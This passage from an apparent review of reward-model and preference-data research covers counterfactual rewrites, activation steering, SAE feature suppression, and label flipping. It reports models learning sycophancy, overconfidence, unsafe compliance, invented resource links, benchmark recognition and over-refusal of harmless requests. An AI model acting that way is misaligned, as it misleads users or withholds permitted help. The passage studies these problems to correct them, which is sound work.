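A concept may predict choices only because it occurs with something nobody measured, such as how well informed an answer is. Even a joint regression can't rule this out, and collecting more pairs of the same kind won't help, because the two properties will keep occurring together. To separate them, a researcher has to change one deliberately and see whether the judgement changes.

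Researchers can test whether a concept changes a judgement by altering the text of a response and having a person or a model judge both versions. This tests the concept as it appears to a reader. They can also alter a model's activations as it processes the unchanged text. This requires access to the model's internals, and it tests a direction or feature that the researchers believe represents the concept.

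### Rewriting a response, then rewriting it back

A counterfactual rewrite should change one attribute of a response and leave the rest as it was. A short program could do this for emojis in the hot dog answers by deleting them without changing any words. Most concepts are harder to isolate. Making the direct answer more hedged takes a language model, which may also fix a typo, choose more formal words and add a sentence. Any change in score then combines the effect of hedging with the effects of the other edits.

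Reber and colleagues (2024) introduced RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), which rewrites each response twice to cancel these side effects. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) applied RATE by having a language model add the attribute to the original response and then remove it from the result. They compared the two rewrites and left the original out of the comparison.

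Let r be the original's score, τ the effect of the attribute, δ the side effects after one rewrite and δ′ the side effects after two:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | r |
| Attribute added | r + τ + δ |
| Attribute added, then removed | r + δ′ |

Comparing the first rewrite with the original gives τ + δ, while comparing the two rewrites gives τ + δ − δ′. If the second rewrite causes no further side effects, δ′ equals δ and only τ remains. That is plausible for typos, since a corrected typo needs no second correction. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.3, the single rewrite gives 0.8 and the double rewrite gives the correct 0.5. But if the text becomes a little more formal with each rewrite, δ′ could be 0.6. The double rewrite would then give 0.2, which is as far below the correct value as 0.8 is above it.

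Rewriting twice also can't cancel side effects that depend on the direction of the rewrite. Adding hedges lengthens a response and removing them shortens it, so the two versions will still differ in length. Comparing the finished pairs on length, formatting and other features likely to change with the concept would show how large the remaining differences are.

### Five attributes, tested on models and people

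Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of this kind for length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o wrote the original answers and all the rewrites. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness questions were about research on language processing.

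Four reward models and three model judges then chose between the two versions. So did people, with three annotators per pair and a majority vote. The paper reports how often each judge preferred the version with more of the attribute, which it calls skew. It also reports how often a model's choice differed from the human majority, which it calls miscalibration. The table gives the figures for reward models:

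| Attribute | People preferred more of it | Reward models preferred more of it | Models differed from the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | Under 44% |
| Structure | About the same as the models | 89.5% | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly less often than people | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | Less often than the models | About 61% | Over 50% |

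(The limit for length is calculated from the average over all five attributes.)

Structure had the largest effect on reward models but caused the least disagreement between them and people, because people liked it just as much. A large effect is therefore a bias only if people judge the same pairs differently.

The length result helps show whether people like longer responses for the extra words or the extra information. GPT-4o was instructed to make each response longer and change nothing else, so it presumably added mostly padding. People chose the longer version only about a third of the time (95% interval about 24% to 44%, from 89 usable pairs), so they clearly preferred the shorter one, whereas the reward models favoured the longer one. The human result suggests that annotators who favour long responses elsewhere do so largely for what the responses contain.

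Model judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also differed from people most on length and vagueness. They differed from the reward models on sycophancy, choosing the more agreeable answer about 75–85% of the time. All three judges are now old, so the gaps may be a different size in current models.

The disagreement rates are harder to interpret than the preference rates, because people often disagreed with one another. The paper's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three annotators who voted by coin toss would be unanimous a quarter of the time and score 75% on average. The annotators scored 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. They could declare a tie, which lowers the chance score slightly, but the majority votes on these two attributes evidently contain little information about individual pairs, so a model could share people's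 overall leaning and still differ from the majority on many pairs.

Agreement on vagueness was much higher, at 85.7%, but those annotators were three members of the research team, who knew what they were testing. The vagueness rewrites may also have changed more than vagueness. In the example the paper prints, the specific answer is continuous prose and the vague one is a series of labelled topics, so the reward models' strong preference for structure could explain part of their preference for vague answers like this one. The printed instruction for removing structure is also identical to the one for removing sycophancy. This is probably a copying error, since both people and models responded strongly to something in the structure pairs, but it is worth checking whether those pairs differ in structure.

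Bharadwaj and colleagues then tested whether training could reverse these preferences. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given attribute, added it to the rejected response, and fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs. The models' preference fell by 30 points for vagueness, 26 for jargon and 15 for length. Their disagreement with people clearly fell for vagueness and jargon. For length it fell by 3.4 points, with an interval from −17.8 to +11.0, so it may not have changed. The models' preference for structure had matched people's, but it also fell by about 10 points, because the new pairs always had the attribute in the rejected response.

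### Adding a direction or suppressing a feature

To test a concept inside a model, a researcher lets the model read a response up to some layer, edits the activation h there, and lets the remaining layers compute a reward from the edited activation. The two most common edits are

$$h' = h + \alpha v \qquad \text{and} \qquad h' = h - z_j d_j$$

The left-hand edit adds α times a concept direction v of length 1. The right-hand edit suppresses SAE feature j by subtracting its activity z_j times its direction d_j. If an emoji feature raises the reward, suppressing it should lower the scores of responses with emojis and leave others unchanged. Adding an emoji direction would affect every response, including those without emojis.

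An early experiment from 2024 combined these edits with changes to the text. It used an open preference model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF, and SAEs for six layers, each with about 32,000 features. Suppressing every feature would have taken too much computation, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients, shortlisted 300 features and suppressed those one at a time. Several features resembled crude rules. Web addresses, repeated text and "I don't know" lowered the reward, while thanks and admissions that the user was right raised it.

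Tests on edited responses confirmed these rules. For example, adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about Paris raised its score. Suppressing the matching features usually reversed only part of the change in score. Other features may have caused the rest, or the edits may have changed the text in other ways. The model was weak even for its time, so the rules themselves are weak evidence about current reward models.

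### Straight lines at the last layer

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for experiments of this kind and applies it to two open reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM. For each of six concepts, including agreement, verbosity and hedging, the library computes a direction from the average difference between contrastive pairs, scales it to length 1 and adds it in amounts from −2 to 2. On Skywork, the reward rose almost linearly, by 1.002 per unit for agreement. Nadaf takes this as a strong sign that the model represents the concept as a linear direction.

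However, the last layer would produce a straight line for any direction whatsoever. A reward model's final step is linear, r = w·h + b, so adding αv just before it gives

$$r(h + \alpha v) - r(h) = \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

The slope is w·v, whether v represents agreement or nothing at all. The paper doesn't state which layer the published curves come from, but the last layer is the library's default and the numbers fit it. If the edit is at the last layer, dividing a concept's slope by the cosine of the angle between v and w should give the length of w every time. For Skywork's six concepts, the result is always between 2.82 and 2.95. (Llama models rescale the activation just before the reward head, which would explain small deviations.)

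At the last layer, the slope also adds almost nothing to an ordinary comparison of scores. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for texts with and without the concept, and r̄⁺ and r̄⁻ are their average rewards, then

$$w \cdot v = \frac{w \cdot \overline{(h^{+} - h^{-})}}{\big\|\overline{h^{+} - h^{-}}\big\|} = \frac{\bar r^{+} - \bar r^{-}}{\big\|\overline{h^{+} - h^{-}}\big\|}$$

again leaving aside the rescaling. A positive slope means that the model gave the texts with the concept higher scores, which one could have found out without editing anything. It can't show whether the concept or something else in those texts was responsible. Skywork's slopes are positive for all six concepts, including both confidence (0.766) and hedging (0.711), which are near opposites. The example texts for each concept may simply have been better than their counterparts.

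Nadaf's own tests with altered text don't match the slopes either. Adding either the verbosity or the agreement direction raised Skywork's reward, but Skywork gave lower scores to responses three or four times as long as the originals and strongly penalised flattering agreement with false claims. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery, but the agreement direction could equally reflect the quality of its examples, and the tests used only two or three pairs per attribute. Adding the directions at a middle layer, where the rest of the network could respond in any way, would be a real test of whether the reward depends on them.

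ArmoRM's slopes were about 1% as large as Skywork's, but its rewards are also on a much smaller scale. For helpfulness, the average difference between two responses was 0.08 on ArmoRM and 6.4 on Skywork. In proportion to these differences, the two models' slopes are similar, though Nadaf interprets ArmoRM's as a weak response to concepts.

Nadaf also tested whether a component's direct contribution to the reward predicts the effect of replacing its activations. For one pair of responses in each of three categories, Nadaf replaced each component's activations on the preferred response with those from the rejected one. The rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.256 on Skywork and −0.027 on ArmoRM. For the helpfulness pair on Skywork, components in the last layers contributed most, but replacing the first layer's feedforward component changed the reward most, by 30 units,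 almost five times the typical difference between two responses. The procedure copies activations position by position even where the responses contain different words, so in the first layer it may just scramble the text.

### Suppressing formatting features

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) edits earlier layers, where the effect on the reward isn't guaranteed to be linear. The method is meant to stop reward models from favouring Markdown formatting. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 responses in Markdown and then remove only the formatting symbols. The resulting counterfactual pairs are unusually clean because the words are meant to stay the same and a program can check that no symbols remain.

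They ran both versions through a reward model and encoded the activations with SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B, the model most of their reward models were built from. For each feature, they calculated how much more active it was on the Markdown version and how much that difference varied between pairs. They chose the ten features with the largest and most consistent differences, set them to zero in the first ten layers, and passed the SAE's reconstruction on to the rest of the model.

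RM-Bench, the benchmark they used, compares correct answers with incorrect ones in different styles. The incorrect answer has the richer formatting on the Hard split and the correct one has it on the Easy split. On the Normal split their formatting is the same. The table gives average accuracy over six reward models, calculated from the paper's results:

| Split | Unedited | Ten features suppressed | Average Markdown difference subtracted |
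|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1% | 83.0% | 41.7% |
| Normal | 74.2% | 73.1% | 52.1% |
| Hard | 46.2% | 53.5% | 60.8% |

Suppressing the features raised accuracy on the Hard split by 7.3 points, with gains from 3.4 to 10.3 points for individual models. Accuracy on the Easy split fell, as expected if formatting had been helping the models there. If formatting had no influence, accuracy on the two splits should be about equal. Suppression narrowed the gap between them from 42 points to 30, so the ten features account for less than a third of it. The main results don't include a control that passes activations through the SAE without suppressing anything. Reconstruction alone changes the rewards somewhat, so this control would show how much of the gain comes from the chosen features.

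The last column shows a simpler edit that subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain activations. Accuracy fell close to chance overall, and Sun and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires an SAE. This conclusion is too strong because the comparison is unfair to simpler methods. The edit subtracts the same vector from both responses, regardless of their formatting. If the rest of the network were linear, this would shift both scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged. The large drop must therefore come from nonlinear effects, perhaps because the edit produces activations that do not normally occur in the model. A fairer alternative would remove each response's own component along the Markdown direction, as Mukherjee and Sitaram did for length in model judges.

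Features chosen on Skywork's reward model also worked on five others. On one of them, a reward model from the Tulu family, the edit raised Hard accuracy by 28.4 points but lowered Normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%. Both answers on the Normal split have the same formatting, so the edit must also have removed something useful.

A feature's description needs checking before anyone uses it to decide what to edit. GPT-4o mini described one feature as responding to sections that highlight key attributes of items or concepts, but in the examples the feature responds to the asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown. Someone who relied on the description might think that suppressing this feature would make the model ignore an answer's main points.

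### Two attempts to remove a preference for length

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, selected individual neurons whose activity after the last token correlated with one of five surface features, such as response length or the number of exclamation marks. During scoring, they held these neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values so that they no longer differed between responses.

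Editing the neurons that track length hardly affected the preference for length. On RewardBench pairs in which the better response was shorter, the edit raised the accuracy of a reward model called FsfairX from 77.93% to 78.02%. Subtracting a small penalty for every character raised it to 85.12%, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on pairs where the better response was longer. The second reward model gained 0.08 points from the neuron edit. When the researchers used that model's scores to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the edit left the average length of Llama's answers almost unchanged (2,201 against 2,193), while the penalty reduced it to 1,571. The edit raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 4.4 points, so it may have helped in some way unrelated to length. Apparently, either these reward models don't reward length through the neurons that track it, or other parts of the network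 compensate for the edit.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, leave the activations alone and edit the weights w of the reward head. Their method learns one feature for each named attribute, using both natural differences between responses and controlled rewrites. It then finds the direction C in the activations that varies with the feature and reduces the reward's dependence on it:

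$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

With λ = 1, moving along C no longer changes the reward. The method chooses λ separately for each attribute and limits how much accuracy may fall on held-out preference pairs. For a new dataset, it decides which attributes to correct without seeing the preference labels. Across five reward models, combining several corrections raised accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench's Hard split and by 18.0 points on a set of Arena pairs in which style conflicts with the preferred answer. Ignoring style helps on both test sets, so these gains don't show what happens when a longer or better-formatted answer is also the better one. Liu and colleagues report that language models selected or trained with the edited scores wrote less unnecessary text, at similar quality.

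### When a strong association predicts a large effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why features chosen by correlation can have little effect when edited. Let F(H) be a model's output for activation H, and let Δ(H) be the edit. For a small edit, the average change in output is approximately

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\big]$$

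The gradient ∇F measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each entry of the activation. Regressing the output on a feature's activity gives another prediction, ρ, for the same edit. The two can differ greatly, as the paper's simplest example shows. Suppose an activation has two entries that are always equal, H = (X, X), and the output is the second entry. A regression on the first entry fits perfectly with slope 1, so ρ = 1. But raising only the first entry has no effect on the output, so α = 0.

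In preference terms, the first entry could represent emojis and the second directness, in a dataset where every response has both or neither. Even a joint regression can't separate their effects in such data. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an edit moves activations in a direction along which the observed activations never vary, the observed activations and outputs are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign, unless one makes further assumptions about the model.

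When ρ and α differ, the gap comes from three sources, which the paper separates exactly:

- **Curvature.** A regression fits one slope across responses that may be far apart. If the reward rises with the first list and then stays flat, the fitted slope is positive, but adding to a response that already has lists does nothing.
- **Companions.** The regression credits a feature with the effects of whatever varies with it, including the model's activity at other tokens. The edit changes only the feature.
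- **Uneven edits.** Suppressing a feature changes some responses more than others. The average effect depends on whether the feature is most active where the output is most sensitive to it.

A strong association should predict a large effect if the output responds roughly linearly, the feature varies independently of other things that affect the output, and the regression uses the same tokens that the edit changes. A steering edit of fixed size avoids the problem of mismatched tokens, but the first two conditions must still hold.

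Guo and colleagues tested this on four pairs of a language model and an SAE, using tasks such as naming a country's capital. For features chosen by one discovery method, the gradient estimate was typically only 3–5% as large as the regression slope. The effects of small steering edits matched the gradient estimates almost exactly. When the researchers suppressed single features, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, and regressions did so in 17–35%. The regressions did worse than guessing partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. They read only the last token, where many of the features were never active.

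The models in these experiments were answering questions, not judging responses, so the percentages may not carry over to reward models. But the mathematics applies to any smooth output, including a reward. A researcher with access to a reward model could therefore improve on a list of correlated features with little computation, by calculating the gradient of the reward for each response, ranking features by their estimated effect, and suppressing the top ones to measure their real effect. The last step is necessary for large edits. When Guo and colleagues steered with five times a feature's highest observed activity, the actual effect differed from the estimate by more than half for most features.

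This may be why Sun and colleagues had more success with formatting than Shinoda and colleagues did with length. Sun and colleagues selected features using pairs with the same words but different formatting, which controlled for most of the other attributes that usually vary with formatting. Shinoda and colleagues selected neurons using ordinary responses, in which length varies with detail, structure and much else. The two studies also used different models, attributes and kinds of edit, so a direct comparison would have to vary only the selection rule.

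### Testing what moves people

Editing a reward model's activations shows what changes that model's scores, but not what changes people's choices, even if the model predicts those choices well. If suppressing a list feature lowers a response's reward by two points, the reward model evidently relied on lists. But it may have learned to do so only because annotators preferred well-organised answers, which often contained lists. Testing whether people care about the lists themselves requires showing them altered text.

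For jargon, observational data and comparisons of rewrites gave opposite results. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train their four reward models. When only one response contained jargon, it was the chosen one 54.4% of the time, so an observational analysis would have found a slight preference for jargon. But when people compared rewrites that differed mainly in jargon, they chose the more technical version only 20.9% of the time. Differences in the questions and annotators could explain some of the reversal. It could also arise if jargon in ordinary data tends to accompany expertise, which people like.

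Such tests need more pairs than *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for a preference rate near 50% extends about 10 percentage points either way. Reliably distinguishing a 55% preference from 50% takes about 800 pairs. Giving the reward model the same pairs lets researchers compare its preferences with people's. A separate group of annotators can check whether the two versions in each pair differ in anything besides the intended attribute.

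The result still depends on the annotators and the questions. Most of the annotators for *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were English speakers in the United States and Britain who had passed a test for AI-related work, and the questions used to test jargon were short questions from a public chatbot site. Doctors comparing answers to clinical questions might well prefer the technical version.

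## Deciding whether a preferred concept is desirable and acting on the finding

A researcher who finds that a concept goes with preferred responses can conclude that models should show more of it only if three claims hold. The concept must have led annotators to choose those responses. The annotators must stand by their choices once they understand what they were choosing. And what they endorse must be good for users and for anyone else the responses affect. Each of these claims probably fails in some cases in commonly used datasets.

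### From an association to a cause

Movva and colleagues attribute the 34-point penalty for sustainability on Community Alignment to the topic's irrelevance to most of the prompts. If they are right, the penalty is not a good reason to train models to avoid the subject. They also argue that a general dislike of environmentalism is unlikely because 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. This political argument is weak on its own, since plenty of centrists have no strong feelings about the environment, but irrelevance is a good explanation even without it.

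Rewriting responses to add or remove mentions of sustainability would show whether they change people's choices, but even a clear result might not apply to other prompts. Adding eco-friendly tips to advice about evening wear probably makes people like it less, but such tips could improve an answer about cutting a household's energy use. Annotators therefore seem to dislike irrelevance more than sustainability itself, but a reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalise either. If it learned to penalise sustainability, it would give low scores to good answers about energy use.

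Movva and colleagues suggest that developers who notice such an association should sample responses that protect against it. For sustainability, they could add prompts about recycling or home insulation, where the better response has to discuss the environment.

### From a choice to an endorsement

HH-RLHF's annotators disfavoured uncertainty. Responses that express uncertainty or deflect the question have a win rate 14 points lower, and responses that give advice instead of asking a clarifying question have a win rate 7 points higher. Each contrast occurs in about a quarter of pairs. These choices are understandable, because a reply that professes confusion doesn't help the user. But few annotators would endorse a rule that a model should never admit doubt. Movva and colleagues warn that a model may learn that rule, and they cite earlier research in which training on HH-RLHF increased overconfidence.

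The problem is worst when annotators can't check the answers. Suppose they want a direct answer only if it is right, and 30% of the direct answers are wrong. If they can't tell which, they will choose the direct answer every time, and they would reverse 30% of their labels if they knew which answers were wrong.

The analysis can't show how often this happened, partly because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, from all seven datasets. Removing them was reasonable because correctness may matter more to annotators than everything else on such questions, and text embeddings are unlikely to represent it. A regression would therefore attribute its effect to other features that correlate with it.

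However, the filter also removes the questions on which it is easiest to tell justified doubt from needless hedging. The results therefore can't show whether annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, or whether good formatting makes them overlook errors. To study this, a researcher could keep a set of questions with known answers, mark each response as right or wrong, and let the coefficient for uncertainty depend on whether the more confident response was right.

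Even well-informed people may change their minds with experience. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 1,996 people talked to AI models over a month and rated each conversation. Some models sought a personal relationship with the user and others avoided one. Participants initially found the relationship-seeking models more appealing but no more useful, and the appeal declined with continued use. The study concludes that short-term preferences, like those developers typically use for training, overestimate people's long-term approval of this behaviour. Asking the same annotators again after a few weeks would be a simple way to find out which preferences last.

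### From endorsement to benefit

The 31-point penalty for refusals on Chatbot Arena is different, because many voters would probably stand by it. One model gave them what they asked for and the other didn't. Movva and colleagues confirmed that where the refusal feature is largest, one response correctly refuses a toxic request while the other often produces unsafe content. Three of the five features with the largest effects on Arena votes are potentially unsafe in this way. A user who wants help harassing a neighbour may be satisfied with the answer, but their vote doesn't reflect the harm to the neighbour. Some voters may only have been testing the models' limits and caused no harm, but a reward model trained on their votes would still learn to favour compliance.

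What people endorse can also be bad for them. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then chose the one they most wanted to continue talking to. The sycophantic system was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but not significantly more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. Participants had tried all three systems, so their choice was more considered than a typical vote. However, the harm to human interaction described in the paper's title would not have been apparent in a short conversation with an AI system.

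Researchers can ask raters about preference and benefit separately. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), raters ranked responses to people seeking well-being advice twice, first by overall quality and then by long-term benefit, taking into account whether the person could follow the advice and keep following it. Where the two rankings differ, training on the overall ranking alone would be risky. The long-term ranking is still a prediction, so it can't replace checking what happened to the people who received the advice.

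### Clinicians' preferences and clinical safety

Clinicians should be better placed than most annotators to prefer what is good for patients. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preferred, Not Safer*. More than 700 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 blinded comparisons of 13 language models' answers to clinical questions. Clinicians also scored answers on several criteria, from −2 (a severe failure, such as dangerous advice) through −1 (a notable problem that could mislead) to +2 (a strong answer). Elhassan's team counts any score of −1 or below as a failure and focuses on harmlessness and accuracy.

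The paper concludes that preference is a poor proxy for safety. It contrasts the most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, which failed on 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings, with a more conservative model that failed on 7.2%. This contrast is weak evidence that preference rankings put safer models lower, because the more conservative model appears to be Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second in preference with a confidence interval that overlaps the leader's.

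They also report a correlation of −0.61 between preference and failures of harmlessness, and interpret it as a conflict between preference and safety. If preference means a model's Bradley-Terry score, a negative correlation would mean that preferred models failed less often, which is the opposite of a conflict. It would indicate a conflict only if they measured preference by rank, where 1 is the most preferred. But the scores and failure rates they list for 12 models give a correlation of only −0.06, so preference seems to have been almost unrelated to harmlessness across models.

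Even this is hard to interpret, because the models did not all answer the same questions. Models that could read images received difficult image-based cases more often. On electrocardiograms, 89.9% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy, compared with 0.5% in endocrinology, so the mix of questions could easily change a model's failure rate.

The better evidence comes from about 5,000 comparisons in which the same clinician chose between two answers and scored both. The percentages below follow from the rates that Elhassan and colleagues report:

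| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Equal scores | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that 46% of votes carried no positive signal about harmlessness, but in most of those cases the clinician had given both answers the same score, so there was no safer answer to choose. When the scores differed, clinicians chose the safer answer 93% of the time and the more accurate one 97% of the time. These figures may be too high, because clinicians may have adjusted their scores to match the answer they preferred. Having some clinicians choose and others score would avoid this.

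They also compared how well two groups of features predicted the choices, using a pseudo-R² that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Harmlessness and accuracy reached 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness reached 0.588. They call the second group surface features and conclude that these outweigh safety, but completeness is more than a surface feature in medicine, where leaving out a warning sign can be dangerous. The two groups also overlap heavily in what they predict, since all the features together reached only 0.731.

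The clinicians' choices therefore followed their own safety judgements quite closely. A preference ranking is still a bad safety test, because a vote shows which answer was better, not whether either was acceptable. A model can win most of its comparisons and still give dangerous advice if its competitors are worse. Anyone deciding whether to deploy a model in a hospital needs its failure rate, preferably for each specialty.

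### The case for using preference data

Despite these problems, preference labels have an important advantage over developers' guesses, because they record what people chose when they could see an alternative. Some of the preferred concepts are also clearly ones developers should want. On Community Alignment, direct answers with concrete, practical suggestions have a win rate 36 points higher. Some annotators cited practical tips as their reason for choosing a response, which is evidence that they endorse this preference as well as act on it. Relevant, specific answers are also good for most users, unless the request itself is harmful.

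Preference data can also show developers that their own assumptions are wrong. PRISM's annotators disfavoured responses that asserted definitive opinions on controversial topics (−8 points), but they disliked a refusal to express any opinion even more (−14 points). They favoured a neutral, formal tone (+9 points). A developer worried about political bias might have trained a model to avoid controversial topics, but these annotators seem to want it to discuss them in a balanced way. Ordinary annotators do not always favour compliance either. On HH-RLHF, going along with violent or illegal requests lowers the win rate by 14 points.

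### Overriding the voters

Movva and colleagues replaced Chatbot Arena voters' judgement of refusals with their own. They selected up to 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, swapped the preferred and rejected labels so that the refusal won, and trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B on the altered data. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety subset rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% with 1,000 pairs flipped, where random guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on the other subsets, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the original reward model's 95% confidence interval.

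The original score was far below chance, which means that the reward model had learned to prefer unsafe responses. Flipping the labels largely corrected this, although the model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The experiment used one small reward model and didn't train a language model with it, so the effect on what users would see is unknown. Testing the reward model on harmless requests that sound dangerous would also be useful, because flipping labels in favour of refusals could teach it to prefer refusals for those too.

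A flipped label no longer records anyone's choice. Few people will mind this for toxic requests, but the same procedure works for any feature, including criticism of the developer's own products. Developers who use it should publish which feature they chose, how many labels they flipped and a sample of the pairs. Deleting the pairs instead would avoid recording preferences nobody expressed, but the reward model would then be trained on fewer examples in which a justified refusal is preferred.

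The researchers also recalculated Chatbot Arena's leaderboard scores with 1,000 flipped votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to turn an even match into an expected win rate of about 66%, and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Scores for 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points. The adjusted leaderboard no longer measures what visitors prefer, so it should appear alongside the original rather than replace it.

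Elhassan and colleagues make a similar correction that relies more on the annotators' own judgements. They flip a clinician's vote only if that clinician scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. The clinicians therefore judge which answer is safer, but the researchers decide that safety should override the clinicians' overall preference.

### Removing pairs that conflict with safety features

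Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, use features to remove pairs from safety datasets. They trained reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs, then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the reward models' activations. For each feature i, they added up its activity on all chosen responses (h⁺) and all rejected ones (h⁻) and calculated

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}}{h_i^{+} + h_i^{-} + C}$$

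The constant C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it prevents rarely active features from getting extreme scores. The researchers took the features with the largest positive or negative scores and had GPT-4o rate their relevance to safety from 1 to 5. They kept 32 features rated 5, and treated those with positive scores as safe and those with negative scores as unsafe. Finally, they scored each pair by how much safer its chosen response looked than its rejected one, adjusted for length, and removed the lowest-scoring pairs.

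Removing 4% of the pairs raised accuracy on RewardBench's safety subset from 94.86% to 96.46% for a 3-billion-parameter reward model, and from 92.30% to 94.20% for a 1-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on chat questions also rose slightly. These gains are modest. Removing between 2% and 10% of pairs at random produced scores from 91.22% to 92.97% for the smaller model, so retraining alone can change the result by more than a percentage point. Li and colleagues found stronger evidence that the features track safety when they flipped the 5% of pairs that scored highest. The larger model's safety accuracy fell to 75.14%, while its chat accuracy stayed around 90%.

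The method uses GPT-4o to identify which features concern safety and the original labels to determine which of those count as safe. It can therefore find pairs that conflict with the rest of the dataset, but not a mistake that most of the labels share. It would backfire on Chatbot Arena, where refusals mostly lose, because it would classify refusal features as unsafe and remove some of the pairs in which a refusal won.

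### Choosing what a model may learn

Bhalla and colleagues leave the choice of concepts to whoever trains the model. After searching Dolci for concepts that its labels favour, they tested ways to stop a model from learning the unwanted ones. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and compared four interventions:

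- Data filtering removes examples that show the concept, or just the relevant tokens.
- Reward shaping subtracts a penalty for the concept from the reward.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the concept during training and leaves it out afterwards.
- Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the model's activations during training.

Inoculation prompting and activation steering work on the same principle. If an instruction or an edit already makes the concept likely, training has less need to turn it into a general habit. Reward shaping is more direct. With s_u for a response's score on the unwanted concept u, the new reward is

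$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s_u(x,y)$$

If λ is 0.5, a response that scores 2 points higher than another on the concept needs 1 extra point of reward from elsewhere for their totals to be equal.

The researchers first tested the interventions on traits they had planted, such as a habit of mentioning goblins. All four interventions reduced these traits, but filtering tokens worked less well for diffuse traits like cheerfulness than for the goblin habit, which depends on particular words.

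Formatting was harder to control precisely. Targeting one element, such as bold text, often led the model to use fewer tables and emojis as well. Interventions based on SAE features had fewer side effects but were also weaker overall, perhaps because an SAE splits bold text into several features for different contexts. A developer may not be able to reduce bold text without also reducing tables.

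The most important experiments concerned safety. Training on the unaltered Dolci pairs made models refuse fewer requests, both harmful and harmless. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only intervention that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering the chosen responses towards refusal worked poorly and left the models less sensitive to the refusal direction. Steering the rejected responses towards refusal worked better. Many of them were refusals, and steering towards refusal while the model trained on them weakened the training signal against refusing.

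Bhalla and colleagues also tried to prevent four behaviours that their search had linked to particular kinds of prompt. These were going along with users' speculative physics, writing questionable fan fiction, recognising which benchmark a question came from, and inventing links to resources on sensitive topics. DPO increased all four. The best intervention for each behaviour reduced it on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for invented links. Choosing the best of several interventions also tends to make results look better than they are.

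The fan fiction result shows the limits of cleaning preference data alone. Filtering out matching pairs didn't fully stop the behaviour from increasing, and the researchers found many more similar examples in the data from an earlier training stage. Similarly, the model already scored high on general sycophancy before DPO, and the preference pairs contained too little about it for reward shaping to make much difference.

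Reward shaping can also strengthen a concept by adding its score to the reward instead of subtracting it. The researchers used this to make a model more playful. Larger bonuses had a larger effect, but the model's general abilities declined roughly in proportion. With a large enough bonus or penalty, the developer's choice of concept matters more than the annotators' labels. That may be justified for refusing harmful requests, but making a model more playful is a product decision, and the developer should not present the result as something annotators asked for.

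### Letting users adjust the format

When annotators disagree about a concept, a developer doesn't have to choose for everyone. The personal slopes that Movva and colleagues estimated on Community Alignment can predict what each person prefers, but the researchers deliberately applied them only to formatting. In their model, annotator a has an offset δ_a from the average weights β:

$$\Pr(y = 1) = \sigma\big(\alpha + (\beta + \delta_a)\cdot z + \gamma x\big)$$

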